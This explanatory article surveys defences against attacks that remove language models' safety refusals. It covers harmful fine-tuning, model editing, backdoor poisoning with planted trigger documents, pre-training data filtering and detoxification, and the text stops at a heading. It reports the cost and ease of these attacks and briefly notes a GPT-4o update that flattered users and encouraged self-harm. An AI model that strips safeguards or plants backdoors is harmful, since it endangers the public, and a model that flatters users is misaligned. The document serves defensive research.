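# Defending open-weight and closed language models against misalignment attacks

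## What is a misalignment attack, and what does the defender control?

A misalignment attack is a deliberate change to a large language model that weakens or removes its refusals of harmful requests while keeping it useful for other work. Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons, but someone who can train the model further can usually undo this training with little data and money.

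How a developer can defend a model against a misalignment attack depends on who holds the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families are well-known examples of these open-weight models, which many people call "open-source" even when the developer withholds the training data and code. Other developers keep the weights of their models on their own servers and let customers use the models only through a service. These models are called closed. The developer of an open-weight model has to finish its defences before release, while the provider of a closed model can keep defending it for as long as the service runs.

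### Weights, training and refusal

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the next attempt (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A small model has a few billion weights, and the largest have a trillion or more.

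In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. It acquires grammar, facts and skills this way, along with harmful material in the text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. This stage includes safety alignment, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

Developers mostly align models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning they collect instructions *I* together with the responses *R* they want, and adjust the weights θ to minimise

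L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(R_i | I_i),

which makes each wanted response more probable after its instruction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred.

Neither method removes the model's harmful knowledge. In *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) argue that the basic flaw of safety alignment is that it merely teaches the model to refrain from responding. The formula above works equally well whether R_i is a refusal or a harmful answer, so anyone who can train the model further can push it toward harmful answers.

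Fine-tuning is any further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Most of it is innocent, such as when a company wants a model that writes in its house style or knows its products. Updating every weight takes a lot of computer memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix *W* it applies to and learns a correction *BA*, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the correction holds only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. This reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning, which helps attackers as much as it helps small firms.

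### Misalignment in the narrow sense

The term "misalignment attack" follows Gong and colleagues' use of "misalignment" to mean a failure of safety alignment. A model that has lost its refusals does what the user asks, including things its developer trained it to turn down, but it need not have any aims of its own. This sense is much narrower than the one in most writing on AI risk, where a misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers never intended. The fear behind that broader usage is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

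A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that an intact model answers a question it should refuse. Unlike a misalignment attack, it doesn't change the model's weights. Both closed and open-weight models are vulnerable to jailbreaks. After a successful misalignment attack, the model answers such questions even when they are asked plainly, and so does every copy of it that the attacker shares.

Gong and colleagues study three families of attack:

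- System-prompt modification deletes or replaces the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation.
- Fine-tuning trains the refusals away.
- Model editing rewrites a small part of the weights directly, with techniques that researchers developed for inserting, updating or erasing particular pieces of knowledge.

The first family doesn't fit the definition well, because a new system prompt doesn't change the weights. In that respect it resembles a jailbreak, but it requires control of the system prompt. Whoever runs the model has that control, so a person who downloads an open-weight model can rewrite the prompt, while a customer of a closed service cannot.

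### What each defender controls

An attacker who has the weights can use all three families, with any settings. A customer of a closed model can do much less. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads examples, the provider trains its own aligned model on them, and the result stays on the provider's servers, where the customer sends it questions. The customer chooses only the data. The provider picks the training algorithm and its settings, and may filter or alter the data before training.

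On the defending side, Gong and colleagues set out the following division of control.

| Defence | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering harmful data | Partial | Full |
| Detoxification (removing harmful knowledge or behaviour from a trained model) | Full | Full |
| Re-alignment (restoring lost refusals) | None | Full |

A defender can filter the pre-training text, what users send (both questions and fine-tuning data), and the model's answers. A developer who is about to publish the weights controls only the pre-training text, so their control over filtering is "partial". The provider of a closed model controls all three, but the filters that Gong and colleagues tried let much of the harmful material through.

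Detoxification happens before release, when the developers of both open-weight and closed models still hold the weights, so both can do it in full. In the same tests, a round of harmful fine-tuning mostly overcame its effect.

A defender can re-align a damaged model only with access to it. The provider of a closed model has that access because every customer's version runs on the provider's machines. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't see the damaged copy, and someone who removed its refusals on purpose has no reason to send it back to be re-aligned.

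*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. It sorts defences by whether they act during alignment, during later fine-tuning or after it, and notes that the last two kinds presuppose central control over the fine-tuning. A well-meaning downloader can still apply such a defence to their own version, but the developer can't make them do it.

The three rows leave out much of what a closed provider actually does. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, arrange safeguards along a model's life, from training data to monitoring after release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, go through an existing risk framework and flag each measure that assumes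 the developer can still restrict access, watch use or roll a release back. Extending the table with their material gives this:

| Stage | Developer of an open-weight model | Provider of a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Filters harmful text from the corpus | Same |
| Post-training | Aligns and detoxifies the model, and may train it to resist tampering; the result must withstand other people's changes | Same methods, with later controls as a second line |
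| Release | Tests tampered copies, widens access in steps or declines to publish; publication is final | Decides who gets access and to which functions, and can change its mind |
| Customer fine-tuning | No control | Screens the data, chooses algorithm and settings, tests the result before it goes live |
| Use | Can supply filters, which users can switch off; cannot see the use | Fixes the system prompt, filters questions and answers, checks and monitors customers |
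| Incident response | Publishes a corrected version, which users may ignore | Re-aligns, patches, rolls back or withdraws the model |

The two columns are almost the same up to release. After release, the defenses in the left-hand column depend on the cooperation of strangers. The columns differ most in the bottom row. Casper and colleagues describe how OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights.

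The right-hand column lists what a provider can do, but a provider may do it badly or not at all. Screening and testing every customer's job costs money. Full re-alignment after each job costs more, and Huang and colleagues explain that providers do not usually consider it because the alignment data is large and the extra training may spoil the customisation the customer paid for. Closed models have lost their refusals too. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI systems, cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed GPT-4's RLHF protections through the model's own fine-tuning interface.

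Controlling the model also makes the provider easier to hold responsible for harm. When a customer's fine-tuned version gives a harmful answer, the answer comes from the provider's own server, so the provider can hardly deny responsibility for it. Huang and colleagues consider an attacker who does this solely to get the provider into legal trouble, but they think it is more common for a customer to upload harmful examples without noticing them.

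### How easily an undefended model gives way

Gong and colleagues tested attacks on three open-weight chat models of about seven billion weights each, which their developers had aligned differently. Meta had used both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF on Llama-2-7B-chat. Beaver-7B had only RLHF, and Mistral-7B-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, with no particular emphasis on safety. The same models also stood in for closed ones, with the researchers acting as the provider to test its defences.

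To measure harm they put 50 harmful questions to each model, a balanced selection from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. An automated judge, itself a language model trained for the job, then labelled each answer as harmful or not. The share of harmful answers is the attack success rate, and lower is safer. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, write this measure as

ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ_{x∈H} 1[Judge(π_θ(· | x)) = unsafe],

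where H is the set of harmful questions, π_θ(· | x) is the answer that the model with weights θ gives to question x, and the bracket counts 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. To measure usefulness, Gong and colleagues averaged the models' accuracy on three standard tests: HellaSwag (completing sentences), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and ARC Easy (school science). They used a tenth of the questions in each, ran every attack three times and reported the average.

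Before any attack, and without a system prompt, Llama gave harmful answers to 1 of the 50 test questions (2%), Beaver to 20 (40%) and Mistral to 32 (64%).

The automated judge is reasonably accurate but imprecise. People who labelled the same answers got 2%, 44% and 76% for the three models. On the full StrongREJECT set of 346 questions, the judge gave 1.2%, 33.5% and 78%. The order of the models stayed the same in both checks, but a difference of five or ten points between two methods should be given little weight.

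The table shows what happened after fine-tuning with LoRA on harmful question-and-answer pairs from one dataset.

| Model | Attack success, original | After 10 examples | After 100 examples | Utility, original | Utility after 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2.0% | 90.7% | 88.0% | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| Beaver-7B | 40.0% | 78.7% | 86.0% | 65.5% | 70.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 64.0% | 88.7% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 74.4% |

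Llama started with by far the best alignment but ended up about as harmful as Mistral after the attack. It lost less than one point of utility, and the LoRA correction was about half a percent of the size of the model's weights. Updating all the weights with the same ten examples did less damage, raising the attack's success rate on Llama to 43%.

Ten examples were not always enough. Ten from a second dataset brought the attack's success rate on Llama to only 8%, and it took a hundred from that dataset to reach 75%. The 90% figure therefore comes from a good attack, though someone with a downloaded copy loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Training on ten examples about illegal activity alone also raised the success rate by about 61 points on questions about other subjects, as one would expect if refusal is a single general behaviour rather than a list of separate prohibitions.

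The other attacks were weaker or less consistent across models. No change of system prompt made Llama more harmful, while one hostile prompt raised Mistral from 64% to 90%. Model editing broke Llama's refusals but failed on Beaver and Mistral, and often left them less capable. Gong and colleagues also devised a form of fine-tuning that uses harmful questions but no harmful answers. It brought Llama to 83%, which suggests that keeping harmful answers from attackers may not stop them.

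### Newer and larger models

All three of those models date from 2023 and are much smaller than current ones. Gong and colleagues repeated the main attacks on three other models. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 2% to 89% in Llama-2-13B, from 6% to 86% in Llama-3-8B, and from 30% to 80% in Qwen-2-7B.

Hossain and colleagues went much further, running nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights, including the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and five versions that other researchers had hardened. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that complied readily but whose MMLU-Pro score had dropped from 59% to 18%, so it might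 be of little use to a criminal.

Their measure is the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and also grades how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, so it does not translate directly into an attack success rate. All 21 models, including the hardened ones, scored above 0.74 when each faced the most effective attack against it. In a smaller trial, model size gave no protection against harmful fine-tuning with LoRA on 64 examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models of the same families.

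Removing a model's safety training also costs little. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Lermen and colleagues did it to the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing.

The evidence on model editing is less settled. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, report that weight-editing attacks that succeed on earlier models lose their impact on modern open ones. Yet in Gong and colleagues' tests, editing raised the success rate by 49 points in Llama-3-8B and by 44 in Qwen-2-7B, but failed on the older Beaver and Mistral. The outcome seems to depend more on the model and editing method than on the model's age.

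The largest models may be harder to strip of refusals without damage. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes "abliteration", the removal of a model's capacity to refuse, as uncertain at frontier scale and often damaging to performance. Tse and colleagues add that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the risk at that level to come mainly from well-resourced groups. These difficulties are a real barrier for an individual, but a weaker one once somebody else has stripped a model, because a single copy can circulate like any other file.

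### Losing alignment by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety alignment, and Huang and colleagues treat this as a special case of harmful fine-tuning in which none of the training data is harmful.

The most thorough measurement so far comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

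How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended mostly on the type of data. Collections of general instructions and answers weakened them most. LoRA fine-tuning on one of these, Alpaca, raised compliance with harmful requests in all 21 runs on the seven conventional models, by a median of 22 points. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, although the maths problems raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, but it complied with 34% to 59% after LoRA on general instructions and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning on the same kind of data. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the result by as much as 26 points.

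Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning on maths data weakens a model's safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a safer way to fine-tune, reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially degraded Llama-3.1-8B's safety. Cao and colleagues used the same maths dataset on the same model and found its refusals intact. Differences in training settings or in the judge could explain this. Gong and colleagues found an intermediate effect, with a thousand maths examples raising the attack success rate by 8 points for Llama-2 and by 16 to 26 points for Mistral, depending on the method.

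Accidental damage is usually milder than deliberate damage. For Llama-3-8B, Hossain and colleagues measured an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. Even the 0.35 comes from a search for the most harmful settings, which an ordinary customer would not run.

Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal state, then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the end of the request, the probe still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Slightly later, at the last position before the answer begins, the internal states for harmful requests had shifted toward the harmless side. The shift was larger in versions that had lost more of their refusals (the rank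 correlation between the rise in compliance and the remaining separation was −0.87).

So after harmless fine-tuning, a model still seems to carry the information that a request is harmful, but that information is less likely to lead to a refusal. Guo and colleagues reach a similar view from the mathematics of the training process, describing a broken routing mechanism on the output side. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift causes the lost refusals. On requests from sources not used to train the probe, the signal at the end of the request also weakened, to about 84% of its original separation in the versions with weakened refusals.

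Filtering out harmful training data is the most obvious defence for the provider of a closed model, but it doesn't prevent accidental erosion, because Alpaca contains nothing for the filter to remove. The provider can still test each fine-tuned version before deploying it. Cao and colleagues suggest using their probe alongside the refusal rate. The probe takes one pass through the model per request and can rank versions by how much refusal they have lost. With an open-weight model, that check happens only if whoever fine-tuned it thinks to run it.

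## Does filtering the pre-training data protect a model whose weights will be public?

Safety alignment leaves harmful knowledge in a model's weights, so an attacker only has to change how the model responds to requests. If filtering has removed all text about a laboratory technique from the pre-training data, the attacker has to teach the model that technique, which takes more training and a supply of text on the subject.

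Pre-training data filtering aims to keep a model from learning dangerous information by removing harmful text from its training corpus. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes open models, argues that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomber, even if it never refuses. Filtering also suits an open release because it leaves no separate component for a user to switch off.

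A misalignment attack can still remove a filtered model's refusals. The model will then try to answer every question, but its answers on the filtered subject should be wrong or empty. Researchers therefore mostly test filtering with exam questions or by measuring how well the model predicts text on the subject, rather than by measuring the attack success rate.

### Harmful knowledge and planted documents

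Much of the harmful knowledge in a corpus comes from people who mean no harm, such as virologists publishing their results. But an attacker can plant documents on the public web to teach future models a particular behaviour. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests can miss it.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens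 (words or word fragments) per weight, and some of the smaller models got half or double that. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and ran every combination three times.

Planting 100 documents in the pre-training data didn't create the backdoor, but planting 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. In a fine-tuning experiment that trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of planted examples also mattered far more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

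This sets a very high standard for a filter. If an attacker planted 2,500 documents, a filter that caught 90% of them would still let 250 through. The planted documents may also contain nothing obvious for a filter to detect. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others, who taught a model responses to particular prompts without including those responses in the corpus.

The study doesn't establish that such a backdoor would survive in a finished assistant. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team did not put its pre-trained models through realistic safety training. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. A backdoor is of little use to someone who already has the weights and can remove the model's refusals directly. The people at risk are those who download the model in good faith, and to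 protect them the developer would need to check the trained model for backdoors as well as filter its data.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind EleutherAI's post, tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses). Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, pass without further checks. The second stage is a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell worrying biology from ordinary biology and from everything else. Because it reads only the documents flagged by the first stage,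 it needs little computing, which the team estimates at 0.83% of the amount used to train the model.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general text followed by 50 billion tokens with more instructions and specialist material. One model was trained on unfiltered data. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document without using the classifier, which cut 8.42% of the documents in the first corpus and 9.36% in the second. The "weak" filter was the same for the first corpus, but in the second it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so it removed 4.96%.

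O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, to measure what the models had learned. Its questions cover knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself, so the test is a proxy for the real danger. A model can also beat chance without that knowledge, since always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%, while random guessing gives 25%. The team therefore kept 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. They also converted 1,076 questions into a harder format that scores each answer separately, so the model cannot compare the options.

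In the harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, as intended. The team found no apparent loss of ability outside biology on a broad knowledge test without its biology topics, or on three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 documents from which it had drawn the suspicious terms, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences applied after pre-training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

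Ten thousand steps may not be much of a barrier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat that figure as the training needed to recover the lost knowledge, and estimate that the computing would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the text to be harder to get, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. The test by O'Brien and colleagues gave the attacker the same documents they had used to design the filter. Nobody has established how hard it would be to assemble a truly dangerous equivalent, or how well fine-tuning on it would work.

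Besides filtering, the team tried to teach the model falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the biology documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last part of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that text resembling biology, even when wrong, helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

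These results come from text-only models that were not trained as chat assistants and were weaker than other open models of their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP-Bio and used its remaining compute for the filtering experiments.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if the user includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, much like the unfiltered one.

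The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop users from connecting it to a search engine or a folder of papers, which can supply the information that filtering removed. Circuit breaking defended against this better than filtering did, because it impairs the model's handling of the subject even when the answer is in the prompt. Combining the two also protected against several other attacks better than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied relevant abstracts in the prompt.

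O'Brien and colleagues point out that if the information is easy to find, the attacker could read it without the model's help. That is a fair reply for the questions in their test, which a layperson could answer from the abstract. It is less reassuring for a model that can combine twenty papers and work out what to do when an experiment fails, which the test did not examine.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

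Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. In the second *Deep Ignorance* corpus, using a classifier cut the amount of discarded text by nearly half, so many of the documents that the strong filter dropped were probably harmless. Casper and colleagues describe this as a weakness of the approach.

Removing text from the training data can make a model worse, even when the text looks worthless. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied filters that select for quality rather than safety, and found that with enough computing power, using no filter worked best. A crude safety filter may therefore do the most harm to the largest models when they are trained on a limited supply of text.

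Whole-document filters also miss short passages of unwanted text inside longer documents. GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English training documents, some of which contained a phrase or two of French. A whole-document filter would have had to either keep the French or discard a great deal of English.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, remove only the offending words. A model in pre-training normally learns from its prediction of every token. Their method gives each token x_t a label m_t, which is 0 if a classifier judges the token to belong to the unwanted subject and 1 otherwise, and minimises

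L(θ) = −Σ m_t log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

Tokens with m_t = 0 drop out of the sum, so the model isn't trained to predict them. In the first version of the method, loss masking, the model still sees those tokens as context for later ones. In the second version, removal, a blank placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them. Removal makes the remaining text less coherent but leaks less of the filtered content.

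Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical ability while keeping ability in biology. They first labelled a sample of text using internal features that respond to medical content in an existing model, Gemma 2 9B. Then they trained a much smaller classifier on those labels and ran it over the whole corpus. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering individual tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering whole documents did.

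In tests on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, token removal and document filtering both worked better as the models grew. At the largest size, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and about as well on subjects outside biology and medicine.

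Filtering was also harder to undo by fine-tuning than RMU, a leading method for making a finished model unlearn a subject. In a model with 1.8 billion weights, restoring the medical ability took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. This last margin is far smaller than the tenfold advantage of document filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. The two studies used different filters, comparison methods and measures of recovery, so the tenfold advantage may not carry over to other settings.

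Removing tokens about a subject from the pre-training data can make a model better at recognising which questions on it to refuse, even though the model knows less about the subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a token-filtered model learns the easy distinction of familiar words from unfamiliar ones. It could not make finer distinctions, such as telling neurology from infectious disease. An attacker could still train the refusals away, but the model would then answer health questions poorly.

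Filtering is most vulnerable to errors in the labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove anything even slightly suspicious, but this lowers the model's performance in all areas.

### Whether the effect grows with the model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, filtered subjects closer to the real concern: virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, with the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialised code. They express the result as a compute ratio,

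CR = s(filtered model) / s(unfiltered model),

where s is the number of training steps at which the unfiltered model predicts text on the subject as well as the model in question. A ratio of 1 means that filtering removed nothing, and 0 is the ideal.

As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the ratio for the removed subjects fell, while performance on everything else stayed close to that of the unfiltered model. Larger models also recovered less of their ability in the removed subjects after a small amount of fine-tuning (about half a million tokens). Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general language, which it can get from any text, while a larger model gets more of its improvement from subject-specific facts, which the filter removes. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes and caution that the trend may not continue in frontier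 models.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same growth in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. As model size increased, the filtered models improved as much as the unfiltered ones on non-viral proteins, but only about 36% as much at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins.

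But fine-tuning on the filtered-out proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The loss from filtering was concentrated in the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family barely changed. Filtering hurt predictions most where the unfiltered model had done well, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to the effect on any particular one.

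Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning to recover, in proportion to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Part of the disagreement may arise because Maiwald's team gave every model the same amount of training data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that the benefit of filtering eventually reverses, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few examples the filter misses.

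### Filtering in gpt-oss and other large models

Evidence from large commercial models is thin and less encouraging. OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether this made a difference by comparing gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than expected from its general ability.

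Casper and colleagues count this as a case where filtering was ineffective. It is weak evidence against filtering in general, because the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving some datasets. A model trained on half the papers on a subject still sees most of its main facts, many of them more than once. Roland and colleagues found a similar effect when they labelled only half of their data, so that the filter missed the rest of the harmful text. The compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.85, meaning that the filtered model had learned nearly as much about them as it would have without a filter.

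Wallace and colleagues suggest that because halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it, but this offers little reassurance if the model already knows the material.

Anthropic had more success with a classifier that detects CBRN material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed the flagged material and trained new models from scratch. The models' accuracy above random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, and they kept their useful abilities. This reduction is much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the models knew almost nothing about the filtered subject.

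No developer has published a controlled comparison of the same frontier-scale model trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Such a comparison would be very expensive because each version needs its own training run. Developers also disclose little about their filters. EleutherAI noted in 2025 that some model providers reported filtering for safety but none described their methods. What developers filter varies too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future training runs.

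### Why filtering fails for toxicity and refusal

Filtering seems to work for broad technical subjects but fail for simpler tendencies, such as using toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Groups led by Maini and by Li trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, then gave them safety training. These models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on Maini's models and found that the filtered versions were not consistently better at resisting harmful fine-tuning.

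Both groups suggested that a model has to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this holds only for what they call propensities, such as being insulting or complying with a request. These require no rare facts, because a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words and learns to follow instructions from all kinds of text. A laboratory protocol, however, is precise and appears in few documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge.

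The explanation fits the evidence, though O'Brien and colleagues offer it as speculation. If it is right, filtering can't protect a model's refusals. Many requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse, such as writing a threatening letter or a fraudulent email, need little specialised knowledge, so a model without refusals will handle them well however carefully the developer filtered its data.

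Very narrow subjects are also difficult to filter out. Casper and colleagues cite work by Wei and others in which filtering for niche scientific topics did not provide a lasting safeguard. One likely reason is that a model can reconstruct a narrow topic from related material. Language models can combine scattered hints in their training data into conclusions that no single document states, so a filter that checks each document separately may not stop the model from learning the topic. Filtering out a wider field makes this reconstruction harder but also removes more useful knowledge.

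### Cybersecurity and other dual-use fields

Filtering suits biology fairly well, because a developer can remove much of virology and still have a useful general assistant. In cybersecurity, harmful and useful knowledge are much harder to separate. Network defenders have to know how attackers break in, and finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of code as writing the program well. Casper and colleagues list offensive hacking and defensive security among the abilities for which the value of filtering is an open question.

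Roland and colleagues made models worse at cybersecurity, but only in a limited sense. They removed cybersecurity research papers from the training data, kept ordinary source code, and measured how well the models predicted text from similar papers. A model that does this poorly may still be good at finding bugs, which they did not test. They acknowledge that when two abilities overlap heavily, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

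Their main proposal is to add a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject, so that a developer doesn't have to remove the same subjects for every user. Text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared weights, so most of the knowledge collects in the module. Deleting the module then has nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the corpus. One training run can produce versions with any combination of subjects, whereas filtering needs a new run for each. The method also works better than filtering when labels are missing. With half the data unlabelled, its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for filtering.

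The provider of a closed model could use these modules to offer virology or security knowledge to vetted customers and a restricted version to everyone else. Rathi and Radford similarly suggest that the developer filter first, then train the missing knowledge back into a second copy. O'Brien and colleagues propose giving trusted users of a filtered model access to a database of the sensitive material, which would take advantage of the model's ability to use information in its prompt. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the modules before publishing, but then hospital researchers, security analysts and attackers all get the same version.

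## Does detoxifying a finished model before release survive later fine-tuning?

A developer who can't afford to train a new model on filtered pre-training data can detoxify an existing one at far lower cost. Detoxification has made some models much less harmful, but in most tests, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to undo the improvement.

Gong and colleagues tested three methods, all published in 2024. DINM edits the weights that seem most closely tied to harmful answers. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of dangerous subjects. SOUL trains the model not to produce unwanted text, using an unusual optimiser (the algorithm that decides how far to move each weight).

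### DINM

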